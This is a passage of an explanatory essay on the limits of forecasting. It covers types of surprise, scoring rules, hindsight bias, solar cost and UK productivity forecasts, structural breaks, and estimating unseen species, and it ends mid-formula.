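# Forecasting and imagining: the limits of extrapolation and whether the unforeseen can be anticipated

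## Forecasting, imagining and three kinds of surprise

Forecasting means making statements about the future that later events can show to be right or wrong. Weather services, central banks, insurers and intelligence agencies all do it. The simplest method is extrapolation, which extends a pattern in past data on the assumption that whatever produced the pattern will continue. For example, if a town has grown by 2% a year for thirty years, a forecaster using extrapolation would expect growth of about 2% next year. Many forecasters now make probabilistic forecasts, which give either a probability between 0 and 1 for a stated event, such as 0.3 for rain here tomorrow, or a spread of probabilities over a quantity, such as next year's inflation. A common starting point for an event's probability is the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in comparable past cases.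 If it has rained on three November days in ten, 0.3 is a sensible first guess for a November day about which one knows nothing else.

Forecasters can estimate the chance of rain only once someone has asked whether it will rain. Critics object that the developments that matter most are often the ones nobody thought to ask about, or the ones that break the trend. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict today what science will only discover tomorrow, and the essayist Nassim Taleb has made a similar complaint about "black swans", rare events with very large effects. Some critics would rather use imagination, usually by writing scenarios, which are detailed stories of how the future could unfold that they present as possibilities rather than predictions. Others think no method will work and people should simply prepare to be surprised. Forecasters can reply that people had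 described many of the supposedly unforeseeable events beforehand, and that a scenario that can never be proved wrong is a poor substitute for a probability.

### Three kinds of surprise

Part of the trouble is that people use the one word, surprise, for at least three different things.

An *underrated event* is one that somebody had described, but to which forecasters gave too low a probability or too late a date. Britain's vote in June 2016 to leave the European Union is probably a case: everyone knew that it could happen, and the betting odds on polling day made it a clear outsider. (Only probably, because outsiders do sometimes win, and a single result cannot show that the odds were wrong.)

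A *broken trend* is a change in the process that produced the past data, which makes a model built on those data fail. The official dollar price of gold was $35 an ounce from 1934 until 1971. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign governments, and the previous 37 years of steady prices no longer helped predict the next ten.

An *unimagined event* is one that nobody making the forecast had described. A physicist listing future discoveries in 1894 would not have listed X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered by accident in November 1895.

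When forecasters consider an event but give it too low a probability, they can improve by looking up base rates, scoring their own forecasts and listening to people with good records. More data of the same sort doesn't help them foresee a break in a trend. Another decade of gold at $35 would only have made an extrapolator more confident. It would have helped to know that the price was held in place by a government promise, which rested on a shrinking stock of gold, and to watch for changes in either. An unimagined event has no estimate to correct. Forecasters can try to think of more possibilities or set aside some probability for an unspecified "something else", but it is not obvious how much either would help.

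The borders between the three kinds of surprise are blurry. Whether an event counts as unimagined depends on who was forecasting, since a novelist or a junior analyst may have described something the official forecasters never considered. It also depends on how specifically one describes the event. In 1894, "some new kind of radiation" was much easier to think of than a ray that photographs the bones in a living hand.

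### Hume on trends, Knight on odds

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the worry about broken trends a very general form. Bread has nourished people so far, and everyone expects the next loaf to do the same. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume asked what argument leads from the past observation to the expectation. The argument needs the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the uniformity principle. Logic alone cannot prove this premise, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because arguing that the future will resemble the past because it always has done so assumes the conclusion. Hume concluded that people expect the future to resemble the past out of habit, not reasoning. Philosophers have offered many replies,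 for instance that logic might at least show that the next loaf will *probably* be nourishing, but none has settled the argument. Hume's problem means that no extrapolation is guaranteed, but it applies equally to sunrises and share prices, so it doesn't help a forecaster tell a sturdy trend from a fragile one.

The economist Frank Knight had a narrower concern, whether there are comparable past cases to learn from. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) he sorted probabilities by where people get them. People can calculate the chance that a fair die shows a six without throwing it. They estimate the chance that a building burns down by counting fires among similar buildings. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they can treat the breakages as a fixed cost. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can neither calculate the odds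 nor count similar cases, because his situation is close to unique. Knight called measurable chances "risk" and unmeasurable ones "uncertainty". He also left room for occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement, which comes close to the unimagined event.

Probabilities also have a place outside casinos and insurance offices. Knight held that the manufacturer's odds are not objective probabilities, but he thought they differed from the odds of a fire only in degree, since nothing is wholly unique. He also insisted that business people put odds on their own estimates. And he noticed that an observer can assemble a set of cases by looking at how one person's judgements have turned out in all sorts of situations, instead of looking for similar factories. Knight thought people did this informally, from experience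 of one another, and scoring rules now let them do it numerically.

### Grading a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is in. The best-known one comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a grade that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. Let $p$ be the forecast probability, and let $x$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, in the form now usual for yes-or-no events, is

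$$B = (p - x)^2,$$

averaged over all the forecasts, with 0 the best possible score and 1 the worst. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores are twice as large.) Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is $q$ and reports $p$. The score she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Honesty is her best policy, and her only best policy. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, a term that *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines in the same way.

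Brier worked through an example of ten forecasts in which it rained on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting the base rate of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale. The actual forecasts, which did a fair job of telling wet occasions from dry ones, scored a better 0.19. The example also shows the limits of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Forecasts of 0.3 on all ten occasions would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone tell which occasions would be wet. Brier separately checked the calibration of a series of 85 rain forecasts. The stated probabilities and the observed frequencies were related but did not match, and he suggested that the forecaster adjust his scale.

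The other standard rule, which *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) credits to Good in 1952, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log_2 p & \text{if the event happens} \\ -\log_2 (1-p) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A forecast of 50% costs one bit whichever way things go, and each halving of the probability adds another. The costs of independent forecasts add up, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains, so a cost of 6.6 bits is about as bad a surprise as six or seven heads in a row. This rule is strictly proper too. The two part company over events that forecasters thought very unlikely and that happened anyway:

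| Forecast for an event that then happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 10.0 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

When an event happens, the Brier score penalizes someone who gave it a one-in-a-hundred chance almost as heavily as someone who called it impossible. The logarithmic score penalizes the first by 6.6 bits and the second infinitely. *The problem with the Brier score* (2004) treats the Brier score's mildness about wrong forecasts of zero as a serious fault, because it encourages people to make them. Suppose the true chance of an earthquake in some period is 1 in 1,000. A forecast of 0 is off by 0.001 and a forecast of 0.003 is off by 0.002, so by the formula above the forecast of 0 gets the better score on average. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) points out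 that, in general, a forecast of zero beats any forecast more than twice the true probability, provided that the true probability is below one half. That seems a bad way to grade people whose job is to warn of disasters. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic rule where the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, as it usually does for rare catastrophes.

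Under the logarithmic rule, a single wrong zero ruins a forecaster's average for good. A floor prevents this by treating any probability below, for example, 0.1% as 0.1%, but *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that the floored rule is no longer proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 0.05%. If the event happens, her penalty is about 10 bits whether she reports 0.05% or 0. If it doesn't happen, her penalty is very slightly smaller if she reported 0. She should therefore report 0, even though she believes the chance is 0.05%.

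Neither rule covers events that nobody imagined, because the organiser of a forecasting contest can only grade answers to questions that somebody wrote. A forecaster could have an excellent score for the year and still miss the most important thing that happened in it. Someone who lists the possible outcomes of a crisis, with probabilities that add up to 100%, has in effect given everything else a probability of zero. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for an unlisted outcome is then infinite, but reserving 1% for "something else" would reduce it to 6.6 bits.

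### Hindsight

When people ask whether anyone could have foreseen a surprise, they already know what happened. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more likely than it seemed beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the standard experiments on it in the 1970s. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, he recalled the influence of Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which described how people blamed the commanders for missing signals that were hard to distinguish from noise before the attack.

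In the first experiment in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. The events were the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. A "Before" group assigned probabilities to four possible outcomes. Four "After" groups did the same, but their passage ended with a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had occurred. Each group was given a different outcome, so most of these students were told something false. The Before group gave a Gurka victory a probability of 21.3%, while students who had read that the Gurkas won gave it 38.4%. For a British victory, the figures were 33.8% and 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons across the passages, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had been told it occurred,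 by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reports that changed the odds most tended to be of outcomes that had seemed least likely.

That alone does not show a mistake. If the Gurkas won, perhaps mountain warfare was harder on the British than a reader would have guessed, and raising the estimate is just learning. Fischhoff granted this, so the second and third experiments matter more. They showed that students could not disregard an outcome they knew, either when answering for themselves or when guessing others' answers. In the second, he told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have *without* knowing it, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In the third, he asked another 94 students to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and the gain was 8.7 points among those who had read an outcome themselves.

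Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, on subjects that include labour disputes, medical diagnoses and terrorist attacks. Attempts to replicate the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between the groups, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The third, Pinto (2024), also failed to replicate the result, but its design and wording are so similar to those of Seda and colleagues that it may report the same data. The bias can also reverse. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and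 negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as *less* foreseeable once they had happened, yet their memory of what they had expected still moved towards the outcome. The size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on the task, so it would be rash to assume it is always 10 points.

The effect on memory may matter most for judging forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the things they believed had happened. Their original answers contained plenty of surprises, events they had called very unlikely that then occurred, but their remembered answers contained almost none.

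*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might help. A forecast written down and dated before the event is therefore much better evidence of what people could foresee than anything they say afterwards.

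## Solar power and British productivity: when extending a trend works and when it fails

Published energy forecasts are dated, so they can be checked against what happened without relying on memory. The International Energy Agency (IEA), a Paris-based body that advises governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* each year, with projections of how much solar capacity the world will add. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known chart of these projections by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest figures and projected that annual additions would stay almost flat from there, but the industry kept adding more each year.

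The main scenario of the 2018 outlook even projected that yearly additions of solar capacity would fall to about 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (pv magazine, 2018). A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor, although solar panels reach their rated output only in full sun. The world added 634 GW in 2025, according to IEA figures in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026).

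pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review of the IEA outlooks published from 1993 to 2022. The review found that they had been largely accurate about total energy demand, but even their most ambitious scenarios had far too little solar power. Defenders of the outlooks usually say that they work out the consequences of stated policies and are not forecasts. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) disputes this, because the IEA itself describes its model as a tool for replicating how energy markets function. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because if wrong assumptions about policy were the only problem, some of the projections would probably have been too high.

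The flat line was an extrapolation too. The IEA held yearly growth constant as an amount, when it had been steadier as a percentage. According to Way, Ives and colleagues in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), solar output had grown by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. They also found 2,905 projections, from models that inform climate policy, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. A forecast that other researchers published in 2010 using only Wright's law came far closer.

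### Wright's law and the random walk

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aeroplanes got cheaper by a roughly fixed share each time the total number ever built doubled. If $x$ is cumulative output and $C$ the cost of one unit, Wright's law is

$$C(x) = C_0 \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b},$$

where $C_0$ is the cost when cumulative output was $x_0$. Each doubling multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. With $b = 0.32$, for example, that is a fall of 20% per doubling, and ten doublings take nearly 90% off the cost.

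Under the generalized form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each *year*. (Moore's original law was about the number of transistors on a chip.) If cumulative output grows at a steady rate, it doubles at regular intervals, and Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast. At 44% growth a year, output doubles every 1.9 years. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that solar module costs have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, or a little over a fifth per doubling at that growth rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws on past data and found Wright's only slightly more accurate. When one was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction.

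Either law needs a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one for the yearly version by treating costs as a random walk with drift. Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$. Then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the drift, or average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Suppose a shortage of silicon pushes up the price of solar panels. Someone who fits a straight line through the whole history will expect the price to return to the line. Under the random walk, the shock is permanent, and the forecaster starts from the new price and applies the usual drift. Farmer and Lafond found this more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

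A forecast made $\tau$ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. New shocks pile up, one for each year, and the forecaster may also have misjudged the drift, an error that grows with every year she projects it. If she estimated the drift from $m$ yearly changes, her expected squared error, measured in units of $K^2$, is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The $\tau$ term comes from the shocks, and the $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in estimating the drift. The fraction in front accounts for also having to estimate $K$, and is close to 1 unless $m$ is small. For a 20-year forecast from five yearly changes, the two terms are 20 and 80, so most of the uncertainty is about the drift. With 33 yearly changes, they are 20 and 12.

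Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They used only six years of data at a time to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. With a correction for these runs, the formula matched the data. They chose the size of the correction to fit the errors, so the match is a little less impressive than it looks. There were also signs that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead.

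The larger worry is how Farmer and Lafond picked the technologies. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster in the 1950s could not have known which group nuclear power would end up in. The back-tests are good evidence that falling costs tend to keep falling at a similar rate, but much weaker evidence that a young technology's costs will fall. Farmer and Lafond also argue that their data contain several broken trends, so the measured errors include the effects of these breaks, and that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless.

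### A forecast for 2023, made in 2013

Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar modules make a good worked example, because the outcome is now known. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. They had 33 yearly changes to work from, with a drift of −0.10 and a $K$ of 0.15. For ten years ahead, the middle forecast is

$$0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 10} \approx 0.30 \text{ dollars per watt.}$$

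The variance of the logarithm, before allowing for runs of good and bad years, is

$$0.15^2 \times \left(10 + \frac{10^2}{33}\right) \approx 0.29.$$

The correction raises the variance to about 0.53, a standard deviation of 0.73. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, and since these are logarithms, that means dividing and multiplying the middle forecast by about 4.2. The forecast for 2023 therefore gives a 95% chance of a price between $0.07 and $1.26, an even chance of one between $0.18 and $0.49, and about a 1 in 12 chance that modules would be more expensive than in 2013.

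Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual cost in 2023 at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. That is below the middle forecast of $0.30 but well inside the 50% range. One result within so wide a range is weak evidence for the method, and the thousands of back-tests matter more. The width is still useful, because a planner who saw only the middle forecast would not have known that the same data also allowed for ten years without any progress.

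Way and colleagues did the same for Wright's law. If the world replaces fossil fuels quickly, their 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. When they tested the method on past data for solar, wind and batteries, most of the later costs fell inside the ranges. But they used the true figures for how much the world later built, which a forecaster at the time would have had to guess. They also argue against "floor costs", the minimum solar costs built into many energy models, because actual costs had already fallen below several of them.

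Baumgärtner and Farmer have since split the cost of solar and wind power into parts. They found that solar modules and the rest of the installation had both become about 12% cheaper each year. Wind turbines had become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm had not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour, a floor that this time comes from the data. They expect solar to reach about $8 by 2050. Extending the trend in the total cost of wind power would miss the slowdown.

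### British productivity after 2008

British productivity, the value of what the economy produces per hour worked, grew by an average of 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and by 0.5% in the decade after, according to *Trend setters* (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025), a briefing for the Resolution Foundation, a think tank. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster since 2010, at first predicted that growth would return to about the old rate within a few years. When it did not, the OBR started its next forecast from the new, lower level of productivity and again predicted a recovery. The Institute for Fiscal Studies compares the forecasts with the results in a chart, *OBR successive forecasts for productivity growth and out-turn* (2025), and concludes that the forecasts have historically been over-optimistic.

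The IEA made the same mistake in the opposite direction. Both forecasters updated their starting points every year but kept a slope that no longer fitted the data, or had never fitted it.

A forecaster who expected the full 2.2% to return at once would have overestimated productivity growth by 1.7 percentage points a year, and after five years her forecast of the level of productivity would have been about 9% too high. The OBR was more cautious. By 2025 it was assuming a long-run rate roughly halfway between those of the two decades, or about 1.35%, which was still 0.85 points above the post-crisis average. The OBR also knew about its errors. Its *Forecast evaluation report June 2026* (2026) explains that the law requires it to assess the accuracy of its forecasts at least once a year. Yet Thwaites and Christensen noted in October 2025 that it had not significantly changed this assumption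 for eight years.

The following month, the OBR lowered its assumption for productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, as *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025) reports, and cut its forecast for growth of the whole economy in 2026 from 1.9% to 1.4%. Productivity growth is still forecast to rise, from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030, according to the journalist Harrison Moore in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*.

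Not everyone thought the cut was overdue. *Navigating in the fog*, from the think tank IPPR, pointed out that the firmer recent data exactly matched the OBR's March 2025 forecast. In City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway*, the economists Wood and Jordan-Doak called it unreasonable to assume near-stagnation for ever just because the last 15 years had been poor. They may be right. A forecaster who waits a long time before giving up on an old average risks doing so just as growth recovers.

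### Why the errors all fall on one side

The econometricians Michael Clements, David Hendry, Jennifer Castle and Grayham Mizon have spent years studying forecasts that fail in this way. Suppose that growth in year $t$ is an average $\mu$ plus random noise. A model fitted to the years before 2008 has $\mu = 2.2$. If the true average then drops to 0.5, the model's forecast will be too high by 1.7 points each year, give or take the noise. The noise cancels out over time, but the 1.7-point error persists.

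More elaborate models often have the same fault. Many economic models assume that growth returns to a long-run average after a disturbance, for example by closing half the gap each year. This works well while the average holds. After the average falls, each low figure counts as a temporary disturbance, and the model forecasts a recovery every year. Updating the average with new data corrects this only slowly. After ten years of growth at 2.2% and five at 0.5%, the average over all fifteen years is still above 1.6%.

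Differencing, which means working with the change from one period to the next, gets round this. The simplest version for growth is to forecast that next year's growth will equal this year's. The old average drops out of the calculation altogether. With the noise left out, the errors look like this:

| Year | Actual growth | Error if forecasting the old average | Error if closing half the gap to the old average | Error if repeating last year's growth |
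|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 2.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break | 0.5% | 1.7 too high | 1.7 too high | 1.7 too high |
| One year after | 0.5% | 1.7 too high | 0.85 too high | 0 |
| Two years after | 0.5% | 1.7 too high | 0.85 too high | 0 |

No column is any more accurate in the year of the break. Differencing helps forecasts recover quickly after a break but gives no warning of one. It also makes forecasts less accurate when there is no break, because last year's noise gets into this year's forecast. If the noise is independent from year to year, the typical error is about 1.4 times as large as that of a model with the right average.

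In *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon (2014) fitted a standard model to the yearly change in Japanese exports, using monthly data up to June 2008. They then forecast one month at a time through the collapse in trade and the recovery that followed. The model's forecasts were too high while exports fell and too low while they rose. A differenced version of the same equation tracked the actual changes, except that it overshot at the turning points. Its typical error over the three years was about a fifth smaller (0.098 against 0.124).

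They also report that Clements and Hendry used this idea to explain why very simple methods had done so well in forecasting competitions. Clements and Hendry argued that these methods did well because they recovered from breaks, not because they were simple, as many people had concluded. The competitions had included no complicated methods that also recovered from breaks. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry later showed that a larger economic model, suitably differenced, could beat the simple rule after a break, so forecasters can use their understanding of the economy and still recover quickly.

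Farmer and Lafond's random walk already has half of this protection. It starts from the latest cost, so a one-off jump does no lasting harm to its forecasts. It would still fail if the drift changed, as it did for British productivity.

### Three types of unpredictability

Hendry and Mizon distinguish three reasons why a forecast can fail, and the Oxford Martin School explains them with dice. Three sixes in a row come up about once in 216 tries. This is an example of *intrinsic* unpredictability, the ordinary chance in a process with known odds. Ten sixes in a row come up about once in 60 million tries. This is *instance* unpredictability, where the odds are known and an extreme result is possible, but nobody can say when it will come. If a cheat hides a magnet under the table and switches it on for his own throws, the odds change without the other players knowing, and their calculations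 no longer apply. This is *extrinsic* unpredictability, which corresponds to what the introduction called a broken trend.

A single shock looks the same whether it is an extreme draw or the result of a change in the odds, but the next few results help to separate the two. Hendry and Mizon use a general bound on probabilities to show that, for any distribution with finite variance, a result ten standard deviations from the average has a chance of at most 1 in 100. Two in a row, if they are independent, have a chance of at most 1 in 10,000. If the average has shifted, however, we should expect results far from the old average. One terrible year for productivity in 2009 could have been an extreme draw, but a decade of weak growth is very hard to explain that way.

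All three types concern a quantity that somebody is already measuring. The scheme doesn't cover X-rays in 1894, because nobody then had a data series in which they could have appeared as a surprise.

### What has to stay constant?

A forecaster extending a trend can ask what conditions must hold for it to continue, and whether anyone can know that they will. For solar costs, the conditions are fairly clear. Under Wright's law, output must keep doubling and each doubling must keep cutting the cost by about a fifth.

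Output cannot keep doubling every two years for long. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then, though they cannot say exactly when. The standard way to estimate such a slowdown is to fit an S-shaped curve to the growth so far. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, finds biases in this method.

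The slowdown may have begun. The IEA expects additions to fall 14% to 547 GW in 2026, the first fall in more than a decade, and then recover to 632 GW in 2030. That is almost exactly the 2025 figure, so its projection is once again close to a flat line. It forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031, as Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. The world had somewhat under 3,000 GW at the end of 2025, so this would be little more than one doubling in six years. For the first time in decades, the two laws give clearly different forecasts. If costs keep falling by 12% a year, modules will be less than half their present price by the end of 2031, but if costs fall by a fifth per doubling, the price will drop by only about a quarter.

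It is harder to know whether each doubling will keep cutting costs by as much. The record of dozens of other technologies is encouraging, but the cost of installing wind turbines is a reason for caution. Recent prices may also exaggerate the trend. The IEA estimates that more than 90% of Chinese manufacturers of solar components are losing money, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026), so part of the latest fall in prices may reflect their losses rather than cheaper production.

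Productivity does badly on both parts. The 2.2% was an average across the whole British economy, and economists have never agreed on which conditions produced it, so forecasters had no short list of conditions to watch. Hendry and Mizon think it possible in principle to foresee a shift, since shifts have causes. But a forecaster has to know the cause and foresee changes in it, which may be no easier than foreseeing the shift itself. Oil prices, for example, help to explain inflation but are at least as hard to forecast.

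The cause of the fall in solar additions in 2026 was public in advance. China, which accounted for more than 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, changed its rules that year so that solar producers had to sell their power on the open market, for much less than before. Installations there dropped by 55% in the first nine months of 2026. In August, the research firm BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 GW of new capacity worldwide for the year, more than in 2025. By the end of November, Øvrebø reports, it had cut the forecast to 556 GW.

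## Butterflies in Malaya: estimating how much has not yet been seen

Solar capacity and productivity are things that people were already measuring. In the early 1940s the British naturalist Alexander Corbet asked about things he had never seen. He had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, and when he got back to England he asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would find if he returned for another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce his table of how often he had caught each species:

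| Times caught | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of species caught | 118 | 74 | 44 | 24 | 29 | 22 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The table leaves out the species he had caught zero times, which were the ones he was asking about. Fisher's answer assumed a particular mathematical form for how common the species were. In 1956 the statisticians I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published a formula that doesn't need this assumption, and it gives 75 new species. Nobody could have described those butterflies beforehand, so each would have been a small unimagined event, but it was still possible to estimate roughly how many there would be.

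### A ball for the unknown

Mathematicians had been forecasting from counts alone since the 18th century. Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if an event has happened $n$ times in $N$ trials, and every value of its underlying probability seemed equally likely before the trials, the probability that it happens next time is $(n+1)/(N+2)$. This is called the rule of succession. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts Laplace's notorious example, in which he put the start of history 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, back and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow.

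With $t$ possible kinds of outcome, of which kind $j$ has come up $n_j$ times, the rule becomes $(n_j+1)/(N+t)$. Suppose someone knows that a bag holds red, white and blue balls, draws ten of them, putting each one back, and gets six reds. The probability of red next time is 7/13. The probabilities of the three colours add up to 1, which leaves nothing for green. In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan made room for green by adding one to the denominator:

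$$P(\text{kind } j) = \frac{n_j + 1}{N + t + 1}, \qquad P(\text{a new kind}) = \frac{1}{N + t + 1}.$$

Red now gets 7/14, and a colour not yet seen gets 1/14.

De Morgan didn't explain why the reserve should be this size. Zabell, in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), describes an urn that produces exactly these probabilities. It starts with $t$ balls of different colours and one black ball, the "mutator". Each ball drawn is put back along with a new one, which has the same colour as the ball drawn or, if that was the mutator, an entirely new colour. After $N$ draws the urn holds $N+t+1$ balls, one of which is the mutator.

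The urn shows that De Morgan's probabilities are consistent with one another, but not how anyone can hold a probability for something they have never thought of. The usual Bayesian method is to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and revise as evidence comes in, but a traveller who has never heard of giant pandas can't put them on the list. Zabell's solution, which draws on work by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman, is to assign probabilities to groupings of the observations instead of to sequences of named species. Suppose the traveller sees ten animals. The first species turns up at sightings 1 and 7, the second at 2, 5 and 10, the third at 3, the fourth at 4, 8 and 9, and the fifth at 6. This division of the ten sightings, which mathematicians call a partition, includes no species names, so the traveller could have given it a probability before setting out.

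If the order of the sightings carries no information, two partitions with groups of the same sizes should be equally probable. Kingman proved that anyone whose beliefs have this symmetry reasons as if sampling from a fixed population of unknown make-up. He also found a natural way to represent ignorance about the make-up, under which the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is $\theta/(N+\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the weight of the mutator relative to an ordinary ball. With $\theta = 1$ and no species known at the start, this is De Morgan's rule.

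De Morgan's rule has an obvious weakness for forecasting. If Corbet's first 100 butterflies had all belonged to different species, the rule would have given only a 1 in 101 chance that the next would be a new species, when almost anyone would have expected one. A heavier mutator would help, but the forecaster needs some way to choose its weight. The evidence for that choice is the number of species seen once, twice and so on. Zabell credits Alan Turing with first noticing the value of these counts, while breaking codes during the Second World War.

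### From the next catch to the next expedition

Good, who had been Turing's assistant, published the resulting estimate in 1953. If $f_1$ is the number of species seen exactly once in $N$ observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new species is about

$$\frac{f_1}{N}.$$

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2026) gives a reason why the estimate works. An observation would have been new to someone who had seen all the others if and only if its species appears once in the data. The estimate is the share of observations for which this is true. If 100 butterflies belong to 100 different species, the estimate is 100%.

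*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976), which shares its main title with the later paper, counted Shakespeare's words instead of butterflies. His known works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 distinct words, counting "girl" and "girls" separately. Of the distinct words, 14,376 appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next word in a newly discovered work does not appear in the known works is therefore 1.6%, or about 1 in 62. De Morgan's rule, starting with no known words, would give less than 1 in 800,000. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is at most $5/(N-2)$ for any distribution. For a sample of this size, this would limit the typical error to about a quarter of a percentage point, but the proof assumes independent draws, and words in a play are not independent.

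Corbet wanted to know about two more years, and for that he needed Good and Toulmin's formula. Suppose that a species turns up at random moments, on average $\lambda$ times in an expedition as long as the first. The probability of catching it exactly $i$ times is then $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i/i!$, the Poisson distribution. Let the second expedition be $r$ times as long as the first. The probability of missing the species on the first trip and catching it on the second is

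$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1-e^{-r\lambda}\right) = r\,e^{-\lambda}\lambda - r^2\,\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^2}{2!} + r^3\,\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^3}{3!} - \dots$$

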